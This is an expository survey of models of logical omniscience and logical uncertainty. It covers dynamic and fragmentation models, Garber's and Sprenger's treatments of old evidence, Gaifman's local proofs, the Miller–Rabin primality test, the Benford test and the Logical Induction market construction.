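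As defined, n limits how far each new sentence may be from the old ones, but not how many sentences the agent can add. If Nora had the premises for ten separate applications of modus ponens, her 1-radius would include a world with all ten conclusions. An agent who could take only one step in total would have to choose one of them.

### What an agent can infer and what she will infer

The word "some" makes these results weaker than they may seem. An agent with time for n steps may use them badly or not at all, which is also Artemov and Kuznets's objection to Duc's step-counting. Nora has time for two steps before she reaches the café, but she may spend them working out what to cook for dinner and still be surprised to find the door locked.

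Skipper and Bjerring's model takes this possibility into account. It also has an operator [n], which describes what is true after *any* n-step reasoning. Doing nothing counts as n-step reasoning, since every world is in its own n-radius. So Nora will have a particular credence after any n-step reasoning only if she has it already. The model therefore describes what she could come to believe, but does not predict what she will believe.

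Berto and Jago object that the model also leaves out what Nora *should* infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people ought to do only what they can, the model at least shows which inferences nobody can demand of her. They also doubt that a formal theory should tell her which of the remaining inferences to make. Drawing every conclusion within her reach would fill her mind with trivialities, and epistemologists do not normally tell people which available evidence to collect.

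That seems right as a reply to anyone who wants Nora to draw *all* the conclusions she can. But she has a reason to draw this one, because it would save her a walk. Elga and Rayo's account of thinking as a choice can accommodate that reason, since it compares the value of a conclusion with the effort of reaching it. They suggest that their proposal could be adapted to a dynamic model without fragments.

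A more serious problem is that an agent can lose beliefs by reasoning. Rasmussen assumes that an agent continues to know everything she knows as she reasons, which requires a perfect memory and an unchanging environment. Hawke and colleagues argue that knowledge can be lost even without forgetting. Mary has checked her tax return carefully and knows that it contains no mistake. She also knows that her very reliable accountant has reported one, and that if there is no mistake, his report is wrong. When she puts these facts together, she begins to doubt her own checking instead of concluding that the report is wrong, and so she no longer knows that the return is correct.

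Skipper and Bjerring's definitions do not allow for this either. Reasoning adds sentences to Nora's impossible worlds but never removes any, and the probabilities carry over, so her credence in a sentence can rise but never fall. If we showed this model's Mersenne the factors of 2^67 − 1, he could become certain that the number is composite while remaining certain that it is prime. He could change his mind only if reasoning ruled out worlds, as it does for Halpern and Pucella's Alice when her test becomes stronger.

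### Forgetting a word and missing a conclusion

The crossword solver and Nora both fail to use something they already have, but the models differ in which of these failures they explain.

| Model | The solver cannot think of "dreamt" | Nora does not believe C |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible worlds | A world where "dreamt" isn't a word is open | A world with her premises but not C is open |
| Awareness | He is unaware of the sentence about "dreamt" | She is unaware of C, though aware of B → C |
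| Algorithmic knowledge | His search does not reach the word | Her procedure stops before C |
| Fragmentation | The word is available only in other situations | Her premises, or the logic linking them, are not available together |
| Dynamic models | No explanation, unless finding a premise counts as a step | She has not taken two steps that she could take |

Impossible-worlds and awareness models do not fit the solver well. He would say at once that "dreamt" is a word if asked, so his open worlds or his awareness would have to change with the question. A modeller could allow this, but would then need something like an access table to describe the changes.

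The dynamic description goes wrong in a different way. From "'dreamt' is an English word that ends in MT", it follows in one step that some English word ends in MT. If we count only inferences, the solver is closer to his answer than Nora is to hers, yet he may stare at the blanks for an hour because he cannot find the premise. An algorithmic model can represent this, because looking up a given word and searching for a word by its last two letters are different procedures, and one may succeed where the other fails.

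Hints can help to tell the two kinds of failure apart. If someone mentions "dreamt", the solver fills in the blanks immediately. If someone reminds Nora that it is Monday and that the museum closes on Mondays, she will probably turn round. We would expect this whether her beliefs were in separate fragments or she had not yet thought about them. But someone who has all the premises of a long proof in front of her may need hours to reach the conclusion, and reminding her of what she already believes will not shorten the work much.

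## Probabilities for sentences not yet proved or refuted

Cole was almost certain that 2^67 − 1 was composite before he found its factors, and he had good reasons to be. Models with impossible worlds allow a credence like his, but they also allow almost any other. Since 1950, statisticians and philosophers have tried to work out which credences are reasonable for a mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

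### Betting on a digit of π

The statistician I. J. Good was one of the first to propose probabilities for such sentences, in his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) cites the book as a proposal to judge a person's coherence relative to what she knows about logic. Her probabilities can then change as she thinks, even if she learns nothing new about the world. Good later called such probabilities "dynamic" and applied the idea to computer chess, where a program's estimate of its chances changes as it analyses more moves.

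Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the standard theory of personal probability, pointed out a problem with it in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). To comply with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

Ian Hacking's reply in the same volume, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, treats the cost of a calculation like the cost of an experiment. Suppose a quiz pays $10 for saying correctly whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. If a contestant gives each answer a credence of 0.5, a guess is worth $5 to her. Computing the digit would make the prize certain, so she should compute it only if the work costs her less than $5. The same reasoning would apply if the prize depended on a coin under a cup and she could pay to lift the cup. The standard theory allows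 this reasoning only for the coin, because it requires her to be certain of the digit already.

To allow the first sum, Hacking replaces logical possibility with personal possibility in two probability axioms, the one about logical truths and the one about sentences that cannot both be true. A sentence is personally possible for someone unless she knows that it is false. In the strict sense of "know" used here, a person can know p, know "if p then q" and know how to use modus ponens, yet not know q because she has never put them together. Nora is in this position on her way to the museum café. The quiz contestant knows that the digit is either odd or even but not both, so her two credences must add up to 1, but nothing she knows requires either of them to be 0.

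Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), agrees with Hacking that we can sometimes investigate mathematics by experiment. His example is blackjack, where people found the best strategy by simulating many games on a computer because the mathematics was intractable. But he thinks the new axioms are much too weak, since they allow any incoherence that a person has not noticed.

Eells suggests that the standard should depend on complexity, so that people must recognise simple logical facts but not very complex ones. Alternatively, rationality could come in degrees, depending on the complexity of the logical facts a person recognises. He leaves others to define a measure of complexity. The measures of deductive distance are obvious candidates, but any standard that requires an agent's credences to respect every simple step at once faces the collapse argument.

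### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit nearest the Sun, moves forward with each revolution. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that it advances by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and this made him more confident in his theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that the standard theory of probability cannot explain this increase in confidence. Let T be general relativity and E the observed advance.

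1. E supports T if P(T | E) is greater than P(T).
2. Einstein was already certain of E, so P(E) = 1.
3. It follows that P(T and E) = P(T).
4. So P(T | E) = P(T and E)/P(E) = P(T), and E does not support T.

We could ask instead how much E would have raised Einstein's confidence if he had not known it. Eells doubts that such questions always have an answer. Without the evidence, a scientist might never have thought of the theory, or in some cases might have died. Garber adds that a rise that would have happened in other circumstances does not explain why Einstein's confidence actually rose.

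On Garber's account, Einstein discovered in 1915 that T entails E. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as she thought of the theory, and would have taken it into account in her first estimate of T's probability. Einstein had to work it out, so a model that leaves out logical learning gets this example wrong. That is a problem even for people who only want a theory of how observations support hypotheses.

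Old evidence does not always raise confidence in a theory. Garber sees no reason for a scientist's confidence to rise later if she designed the theory to fit an observation and knew from the start that it did. Eells agrees, though he thinks she may still gain some confidence from the theory's simplicity or its success in explaining the observation.

### Entailment as a new sentence

One way to represent Einstein's discovery, suggested by Good's approach, is to have him raise P(E | T) to 1 when he learns that T entails E, then adjust his other credences until they are coherent again. Garber objects that this doesn't settle whether Einstein should raise P(T), lower it or leave it unchanged. The approach also fails for Mercury. Einstein was already certain of E, so P(E | T) was 1 before he began his calculation, and the discovery would not change any of his credences.

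Garber instead adds a new sentence R, which means "T entails E", and treats it as having no internal structure. R is then true in some of the model's worlds and false in others, so a coherent agent can have a credence between 0 and 1 in it. When she discovers that R is true, she adopts P(T | R) as her new credence in T, just as she would after an observation. Garber also requires that P(T and R and E) = P(T and R), so an agent who is certain of T and R is also certain of E.

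His numerical example gives both T and R a credence of 0.4. E is certain, so it is true in all four of the remaining cases:

| | T is true | T is false |
|---|---|---|
| R is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| R is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Learning R removes the bottom row, which raises the credence in T from 0.4 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The credence rises because R is more probable if T is true (0.3/0.4 = 0.75) than if T is false (0.1/0.6, or about 0.17).

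This may look like a trick, because R is a logical truth. Garber defends it by comparing his model to a hand-held calculator. A scientist enters only the sentences that matter to her problem, and coherence applies to those sentences as entered. He rejects the alternative of a scientific robot whose language can express everything and which must therefore be certain of every logical truth.

The agent in the example is also certain of "if T then E", but only because she is certain of E. This does not conflict with her doubt about R, since she can be sure the conditional is true without knowing whether T logically guarantees E.

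Eells's objection about extremely complex truths applies here, because the agent must still be perfect at the logic of "and", "or" and "not". But if "everything that is red is red" is one of her simple sentences, she may give it any credence. Switching to a richer logic that covers "everything" would fix this example, but that logic also has unmanageably complex truths, and there would still be very simple truths outside it.

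The boundary can even separate two inferences of the same form. Suppose T and E are combinations of simpler claims, and T entails E by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Garber's agent may fail to see this because she has entered T and E as simple sentences. But if two other sentences, A and B, are related in the same way and she has entered their parts, she must be certain that B is true if A is. Eells finds it hard to see why she would recognise one connection and miss the other.

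### When should the discovery raise confidence?

Garber proves that learning R can raise the credence in T for many coherent agents. For others, it lowers that credence or leaves it unchanged. Richard Jeffrey, writing in the same year, looked for a condition that would ensure a rise. He proposed that learning that T entails something definite about the phenomenon, either E or not-E, should not lower confidence in T. According to Jeffrey, Newton was confident that his theory of gravitation had consequences for the tides before he knew what they were, and counted this in the theory's favour.

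Jeffrey's condition is too demanding for theories that are already probable. Let R be the claim that T entails E, and suppose Einstein thought T equally likely to entail E or not-E. He knew E was true, so if T entailed not-E, T had to be false. His credence in T, given that it entails one or the other, would then be half of P(T | R). Jeffrey's condition requires this to be at least P(T), so P(T | R) must be at least 2 × P(T). If P(T) were 0.6, P(T | R) would have to be at least 1.2, which is impossible.

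Sprenger raises a more basic objection in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014). Definite predictions are a good reason to work on a theory but not a reason to believe it, since a theory that makes more predictions has more ways of being wrong.

Sprenger combines Garber's idea with credences that set aside the agent's certainty about E. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that, apart from E, the agent has a credence of 0.5 in R and a credence of 0.2 in T whether or not R is true. E is certain if T and R are both true, and has a probability of 0.3 otherwise.

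1. Before the agent learns R, P(E | T) is the average of 1 and 0.3, or 0.65. Taking E into account gives T a credence of 0.2 × 0.65/(0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.35.
2. After she learns R, P(E | T) is 1. Taking E into account now gives T a credence of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.45.

The discovery raises her confidence because it shows that T predicted the advance better than she had thought. But this depends on the credences she would have had without E, and Eells thought such credences might not exist.

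Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed a solution in 2015 that, like Sprenger's, allows T to explain E without entailing it. This fits the history better than strict entailment, because Einstein admitted in his first paper on the perihelion that he had no proof that his solution of the equations was the only one. Kinney argues in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* that both solutions are either unsound or insufficiently motivated. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017) that no solution of this type can work, and that the classical theory can deal with old evidence by itself.

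Eells had doubted that any single condition would cover every case. Jeffrey imagined a theory of acupuncture that entails the correct value for the effect of gravity on the colour of light. Learning of this entailment would make the theory less credible, because it would suggest that the theory is inconsistent and therefore entails everything. No general formula determines when an ordinary observation supports a theory, so it seems unreasonable to demand one for logical discoveries.

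### Proofs confined to a finite set

Garber's agent can be unsure whether one sentence entails another, but she must still know part of logic perfectly. Gaifman, who gives deduction no special priority over other kinds of inquiry, instead starts from a finite set of sentences that the agent is considering. A proof counts only if every line belongs to this set, and the agent's credences have to respect only what these local proofs establish.

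Suppose Cole's set in 1902 contained "2^67 − 1 is prime", "2^67 − 1 is composite" and "2^67 − 1 has a factor between 1 and a billion", along with a few general facts about factors. Local proofs show that the number is either prime or composite, and that it is composite if it has such a factor. This leaves three cases, to which he might give these invented credences:

| Case | Credence |
|---|---|
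| The number is prime | 0.01 |
| It is composite and has a factor below a billion | 0.40 |
| It is composite and has no factor below a billion | 0.59 |

The credence of each sentence in the set is the sum of the credences of the cases in which it is true. For example, "The number is composite" has a credence of 0.99. The collections of cases form a Boolean algebra, in which "and", "or" and "not" behave in the usual way, so we can apply ordinary probability theory to them. Only the second case is really possible, but no proof within the set rules out the others.

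Once Cole found his factors, he could add the lines of the multiplication to the set. These lines are a local proof that the number has a factor below a billion, so only the second case remains. Mersenne's false claim behaves like an independent sentence in any set that lacks a proof connecting it to the rest of his arithmetic.

Keeping every sentence but counting only proofs of at most, say, 100 lines does not produce an algebra, because equivalence may no longer be transitive. Suppose it takes 60 lines to prove A and B equivalent, another 60 for B and C, and at least 110 for A and C.

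1. The first two proofs are within the limit, so P(A) = P(B) and P(B) = P(C).
2. It follows that P(A) = P(C).
3. But the proof that A and C are equivalent is over the limit, so the agent was supposed to be free to give them different credences.

We cannot sort the three sentences into groups of equivalents, because B would have to share a group with both A and C, while A and C would have to be in different groups. If we respect the first two equivalences anyway, we will also have to respect, through longer chains, every equivalence that a series of short proofs can establish.

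Local proofs avoid this problem. If every line of a proof from A to B and of a proof from B to C is in the set, we can join the two proofs without leaving the set. There is no separate limit on their length, but a proof that never repeats a line cannot have more lines than the set has sentences. The agent can find everything that is locally provable by applying her rules to the sentences she has and adding each conclusion that belongs to the set, until there is nothing left to add.

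How realistic this is depends on the set. A set of a million sentences may contain a long proof that nobody has noticed, and the agent would have to be certain of its conclusion. Leaving sentences out is also still a problem, because considering a new sentence can complete a proof and make the agent's old credences incoherent. But for a small set the requirements are modest, and the agent doesn't have to be certain of a theorem whose proof depends on many sentences outside the set.

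### Ten tests for a prime

Gaifman's approach makes sense of a common practice in computing. To find out whether a large number is prime, computers often use random tests that can prove a number composite but cannot prove it prime. Michael Rabin published the best-known test of this kind in 1980, building on work by Gary Miller. It works as follows for an odd number n:

1. Write n − 1 as an odd number d multiplied by 2 one or more times.
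2. Choose a whole number a at random from 1 to n − 1, and find the remainder when a^d is divided by n.
3. The number n passes if the remainder is 1 or n − 1.
4. Otherwise, square the remainder, divide by n again and keep the new remainder. The number passes if this produces n − 1 before the exponent of a reaches n − 1. If not, it fails.

For n = 15, d is 7 because 14 = 2 × 7. With a = 2, we get 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. There is no further squaring to do, so 15 fails the test and must be composite, although the test does not give us a factor. Of the 14 possible values of a, 15 passes only with 1 and 14.

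A prime passes for every choice of a, while an odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the choices. The chance that an odd composite number passes ten independent tests, P(passes | composite), is therefore at most 1 in 4^10, or 1 in 1,048,576. The chance that a number that has passed ten tests is composite, P(composite | passes), may be larger, because it also depends on our credence, before any tests, that the number is prime.

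Suppose this prior credence is 1/1000.

1. The probability that n is prime and passes is 0.001 × 1, or 0.001.
2. The probability that n is composite and passes is at most 0.999/1,048,576, or about 0.00000095.
3. The odds that n is prime are the first number divided by the second, or about 1,050 to 1.

So the chance that n is composite is about 1 in 1,050, roughly a thousand times greater than the tempting answer. If n passed ten more tests, the odds that it is prime would be more than a billion to 1, and a fault in the computer might then be a greater worry than an unlucky choice of a.

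A prior of 1/1000 is reasonable for an odd number of about 870 digits, since about one in a thousand of these is prime. If we choose n at random, the prior is an ordinary probability about our choice. But we usually want to know about a particular number. Whether it is prime is a matter of arithmetic, so a fully coherent agent would already give "n is prime" a credence of 0 or 1, and she could learn nothing from the tests. In Gaifman's model, 1/1000 is a permissible credence as long as the agent's set contains no proof that settles the question.

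### Two collections of stones

Gaifman's case for treating deduction like other kinds of inquiry can be illustrated with two collections of stones. One has 47 rows of 53 stones, and the other has 49 rows of 51. Someone who has counted the rows and the stones in each could find out which collection is larger by observation, taking one stone at a time from each until one runs out, or by deduction, multiplying to get 2,491 stones in the first and 2,499 in the second.

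Before she does either, it seems reasonable for her to be unsure. But she is certain how many rows there are and how many stones are in each row. If she also had to be certain that 49 × 51 is greater than 47 × 53, coherence would require her to be certain that the second collection is larger. So if we allow her to be unsure about the stones, we must also allow her to be unsure about the arithmetic.

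Both methods can go wrong, since she may drop a stone or forget to carry a digit. As with the engineer and the bridge, the sensible choice depends on how much effort each takes and how reliable it is.

### Learning logic and falling short of coherence

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed Hacking's idea into an account of logical learning. He argues that the usual arguments for coherence, correctly understood, support coherence only over the possibilities a person has not ruled out. According to one of these arguments, any incoherent set of credences is less accurate than some coherent alternative, whatever the truth turns out to be.

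For the quiz, we can measure inaccuracy as the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If the contestant gives both "odd" and "even" a credence of 0.6, her inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would reduce it to 0.5 in both cases, so she has a reason to switch to them. Credences of 1 and 0 would have an inaccuracy of 0 if she chose the right answer and 2 if she chose the wrong one. She has not ruled out either case, so she has no reason to be certain of one, even though certainty in the right answer is always better if only logically possible cases count.

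On this approach, an agent learns logical facts by ruling out possibilities and redistributing credence among the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that someone fills in a four-row truth table to find out whether a formula is a logical truth, and thinks each row has an independent 0.9 chance of coming out true. Her credence that the formula is a logical truth starts at 0.66 and rises to 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and finally 1 as each row comes out true. If any row comes out false, her credence drops to 0.

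Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, also builds on Hacking but focuses on how people should revise their credences over time. He criticises a related proposal by Robbie Williams, which replaces logical possibilities with the ways a person thinks the world might be. Dogramaci argues that if those ways are unrestricted enough to allow doubt about any logical truth, the proposal requires nothing of anyone. Eells makes a similar complaint about Hacking.

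One of Dogramaci's own norms requires us to revise our credence in a sentence when we acquire a proof that lets us know it is a logical truth. Before then, incoherent credences can be rational. For example, the axiom of choice and the well-ordering theorem are equivalent given the other standard axioms of set theory, but mathematicians could reasonably give them different credences before anyone had proved this. Dogramaci also doubts that we must be certain of Fermat's Last Theorem even now, since Andrew Wiles's first public proof contained an error.

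He still thinks Kelly is irrational for failing to conclude that the bear cub puts her in danger. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, he holds that we must believe a simple or recognised consequence of what we know if we are interested in it, or ought to be. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. Nobody needs to infer "birds fly or the moon is cheese" from "birds fly", because doing so would only clutter the mind. This rule explains Christensen's example without making omniscience the ideal.

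Christensen also compares ideal rationality with ideal chess, which no human can play but which we can still use as a standard for judging human players. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to make some move, whereas a believer can often form no opinion at all. That is a good answer for idle questions, but it does not help the person in Savage's example, who has to risk money on the digit and so needs some credence to act on before she has a proof.

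The same is true of a computer user who must decide whether to rely on a number that has passed ten tests. She cannot work out how confident to be from a norm about proofs, and the odds of 1,050 to 1 depend on a prior that does not follow from the probability axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction, by contrast, is a procedure that assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them as proofs come in.

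## Logical induction and other computable methods

Garber and Gaifman limited their agents to a small set of sentences. Logical induction instead assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic. The basic difficulty is that no program can calculate coherent probabilities for all of these sentences.

### Coherent probabilities for every sentence

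In 1964 Gaifman worked out what coherence means for such a large collection. As Garrabrant and colleagues present his result, the probability axioms still apply, with provability replacing logical truth: provable sentences have probability 1, refutable ones have probability 0, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B are provably not both true.

Probabilities that meet these conditions amount to a weighting of all the consistent ways to assign true or false to every sentence. Only a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute can have a probability between 0 and 1.

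Suppose a program could calculate such probabilities, and that the axioms are consistent and strong enough to prove what any program outputs once it has finished. We can then write a second program, Q, that contains a description of itself and works as follows:

1. Q uses the first program to calculate the probability of the sentence "Q outputs 1".
2. If the probability is at least 0.5, Q outputs 0. Otherwise it outputs 1.
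3. If Q outputs 0, the sentence is refutable, so its probability should have been 0. If Q outputs 1, the sentence is provable, so its probability should have been 1.

The first program is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. But a procedure that keeps revising its answers can still approach coherent probabilities in the limit, because Q would have to wait forever for the final answer. Abram Demski described such a procedure in 2012.

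Being right in the limit is a weak requirement. We could give every sentence a probability of 0, list all the proofs one after another, and change a sentence's probability to 1 when its proof appears. Every theorem would eventually have the right value. But "2^67 − 1 is composite" would have a probability of 0 until its proof appeared, whereas Cole was almost certain of it, with good reason, before he found the factors.

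Other requirements are too strong for a computable method. Gaifman also proposed that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a true generalisation should approach certainty that it always holds. For example, if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, her probability for this claim should approach 1 as she checks more even numbers, even if no proof exists. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and three co-authors, with the same aim, defined probabilities for sentences that Garrabrant and colleagues consider quite desirable. In the same year Sawin and Demski proved that no computable procedure can even approximate them. Their proof covers any probabilities that approach certainty in this way, are coherent in a weak sense, and never become extreme without a proof or refutation. A computable method therefore has to give up at least one of these properties, and logical induction gives up Gaifman's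 requirement about generalisations.

### The Benford test

A useful method should also give sensible probabilities before a proof is available. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a test of this that uses numbers too large to compute.

The numbers come from repeating an operation. Repeated multiplication gives powers, such as 3^3 = 27. Repeated powers give 3^(3^3) = 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number in the sequence is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit. How confident should we be that this digit is a 1?

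Every number in the sequence is a power of 3. The base-10 logarithm of 3^k is k × 0.4771…, and the part after the decimal point determines the first digit of 3^k. That digit is 1 when the part after the decimal point is below log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. As k increases, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with 1. Six of the first twenty do. This is an instance of Benford's law, which gives the frequency of each first digit in many collections of numbers.

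The enormous numbers are a tiny selection from the powers of 3, and their first digits might follow some other pattern. But if nobody knows of one, the only reasonable answer is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. A method passes the Benford test if its probabilities for "the first digit is 1" approach this value further along the sequence, even though it has too little time to compute the digits.

A program could pass by having the answer written into it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also define a general test, which covers every sequence of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin to anyone with limited time. Suppose a quick program k bits long selects some of the sentences. Among the first m it selects, the fraction that are true must differ from a fixed number p by less than

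c × k × √(log log m)/√m,

where c is the same for every program and every m. This allowance shrinks as m grows, so no quick program can go on selecting sentences that are true more often, or less often, than the rest. It is larger for longer programs because a long program can include a list of sentences that happen to be true. Real tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p would almost surely stay within such an allowance, for some value of c.

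The algorithm that passes this test compares a sentence with others that it has already settled. It considers many candidate probabilities, and gives each a score:

1. It takes a rule Y that selects the sentence along with others, such as "powers of 3".
2. It looks for a second rule X that also selects the sentence, and finds the fraction of true sentences among the settled ones that both rules select.
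3. X receives a penalty equal to its length or to the gap between this fraction and the candidate probability, whichever is larger. The algorithm measures the gap relative to what chance would explain.
4. It notes the lowest penalty that any X receives for this Y, and repeats the process for every other short Y. The candidate's score is the highest of these penalties.

The algorithm outputs the candidate with the lowest score. For the enormous numbers, a candidate of 0.5 scores high when Y is "powers of 3", because only about 30% of the settled cases are true and an X that picked out a set in which half were true would have to be long. The search over X also stops a misleading Y from ruling out a good candidate.

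This algorithm makes little use of logic. Adding pairs of "not" in front of a theorem produces an endless sequence of true sentences, and the algorithm gives these sentences probabilities close to 1 only after enough pairs have been added. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove the starting sentence, nobody knew whether the probabilities would converge. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any method could pass their general test and also approach coherent probabilities.

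### Prices, proofs and traders

*Logical Induction*, published the following year by Garrabrant and colleagues, presents a method that is sensitive to statistical patterns and coherent in the limit, but has no comparable bound on its running time. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market where programs trade shares in sentences.

The market depends on a slow theorem-prover called a deductive process, which produces a finite list of sentences each day and never removes any. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A theorem whose shortest proof has a million characters would first appear on day 1,000,000.

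Each day, the market has a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. At a price of 0.75, traders can buy or sell a share for 75 cents, and we interpret the price as a probability of 0.75.

A trader is a program that places an order each day after seeing the prices so far. It may sell shares that it doesn't own, in which case it owes $1 for each one if the sentence is true. There are two restrictions:

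- The trader must be efficiently computable, which means that it has to write out its trading strategy for day n in a time that is polynomial in n.
- Its orders must change continuously with the prices. It cannot buy a hundred shares at 49.99 cents and sell a hundred at 50 cents, but it can buy fewer and fewer shares as the price approaches 50 cents, and then begin to sell.

To judge how well a trader is doing, we need to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled. We can do this with worlds, as in Hintikka's model. Here, though, a world only has to respect "and", "or" and "not" and make true every sentence the theorem-prover has listed so far. Each world gives the trader's holdings a value, which Garrabrant and colleagues informally call "plausible". A world in which 2^67 − 1 is prime remains in use until the theorem-prover has listed enough to rule it out.

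In any world, a trader's net worth is the cash it has received minus the cash it has paid, plus $1 for each share it owns in a true sentence, minus $1 for each share it owes in one. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of its net worths, taken over every day n and every world still in use on day n, is bounded below but not above. This means its plausible losses have a limit but its plausible gains do not. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

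Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem-prover first lists the sentence on day 20, the trader has already spent $9.50 on 19 shares that were worthless in some worlds. From day 20, every share is worth $1 in every world, so the trader has gained 50 cents for each day since it started. Its gain reaches $500 after a thousand days and keeps growing without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

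A trader can also profit from sentences that can't be proved or disproved. If "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, a trader might buy ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the theorem-prover has listed "A or B", these shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

### Selling φ and buying ψ

Suppose φ entails ψ, but a share in φ costs 70 cents and a share in ψ costs 50. These prices are incoherent. A trader sells one share in φ and buys one in ψ, which leaves it with 20 cents in cash. The final value of the trade depends on which sentences are true.

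| World | Owed on φ | Received on ψ | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are true | $1 | $1 | $0.20 |
| Only ψ is true | $0 | $1 | $1.20 |
| Both are false | $0 | $0 | $0.20 |
| Only φ is true | $1 | $0 | −$0.80 |

The last row is logically impossible, but it counts until the theorem-prover has listed enough to show that φ entails ψ. After that, the trader has gained at least 20 cents.

This gain does not break the rule, because one such trade can never be worth more than $1.20, and a thousand of them on different days can never be worth more than $1,200. The rule is broken only if the trader can go on making such gains forever. If φ and ψ kept these prices permanently, the trader could do this by repeating the trade every day after the theorem-prover had shown that φ entails ψ. The mispricing must therefore end, but it can last for any finite number of days.

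Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. A logical inductor would therefore still be one if we set every price to zero on day 23, or if we priced "2^67 − 1 is prime" at 99 cents for the first billion days, whatever the price of shares in the arithmetic that contradicts it. The criterion thus places no limit on how long a single pair of distant propositions can have incompatible probabilities.

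The result is different for an endless family of such pairs. Suppose an efficient program can write down φ₁ and ψ₁, φ₂ and ψ₂, and so on, where each φₙ entails ψₙ. A trader can look at the nth pair on day n. If φₙ is overpriced by at least 20 cents, the trader makes the trade above, then waits until the theorem-prover has ruled out the world in which it loses before looking for another overpriced pair. Checking for this may take more time than the trader has in one day, so it runs the check in the background. It never has more than 80 cents at risk on an open trade, and it gains at least 20 cents each time. In a logical inductor, there must therefore be some point after which φₙ is never overpriced by that much on day n, even if the entailments take longer and longer to prove.

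### How to build the market

The definition would be of little use if no market satisfied it. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to construct one for any deductive process:

1. **List the traders.** Go through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. Run the program for the permitted time each day, and treat it as making no trade if it has not produced a valid order. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on the list.
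2. **Give them budgets.** For each trader and each whole number of dollars b, make a version that scales down its orders so that it can never plausibly lose more than b.
3. **Combine them into a firm.** Multiply the orders of the kth trader with budget b by 1/2^(k+b), and add them all up. Let the kth trader start only on day k, so that there are finitely many traders to run each day.
4. **Set the prices.** Find prices for day n at which the firm's total order cannot gain more than 1/2^n dollars in any world.

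The budgets and weights limit the traders' combined losses to $2. If any trader exploited the market, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gain, and the other traders' losses of at most $2 could not cancel it out. The firm would then exploit the market too. But the fourth step limits the firm's total gain to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds $1. Therefore, no trader on the list can exploit the market.

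The remaining step is to show that suitable prices always exist. Suppose only two traders trade on a sentence. At a price of p dollars, one orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares and the other orders 5 × (0.9 − p), where a negative order means selling. At 70 cents, the first sells one share and the second buys one, so the firm as a whole makes no trade and gains nothing.

With many sentences, an order for one may depend on the prices of others, so we have to balance them all together. We adjust every price by adding the number of shares the firm would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, and keeping the result between 0 and 1. The orders are continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a share only if it already costs $1 and sells one only if it already costs nothing, so neither trade can make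 money. A program can get close enough to these prices by trying one table of fractions after another.

This is why traders' orders have to be continuous. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price, the trader would trade at every price. Program Q had a similar jump in its output, giving one answer for probabilities of at least 0.5 and the other for anything less. A continuous order that changes from buying to selling must pass through zero, so at some price the trader does nothing.

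### What the prices come to reflect

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many theorems from this one criterion. They usually assume that the prices lack some good property, describe a trader that would profit from this forever, and conclude that the market is not a logical inductor.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never owning more than one share.

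These limiting prices are coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the theorem-prover to list it and then gain about 10 cents a day. Similarly, if the axioms rule out A and B both being true, the limiting price of "A or B" must equal the sum of the limiting prices of A and B.

A sentence that the axioms do not settle never has a limiting price of 0 or 1. If its price approached 0, a trader could buy successive shares for at most 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total but could own any number of shares, each worth $1 in some world that the theorem-prover never rules out.

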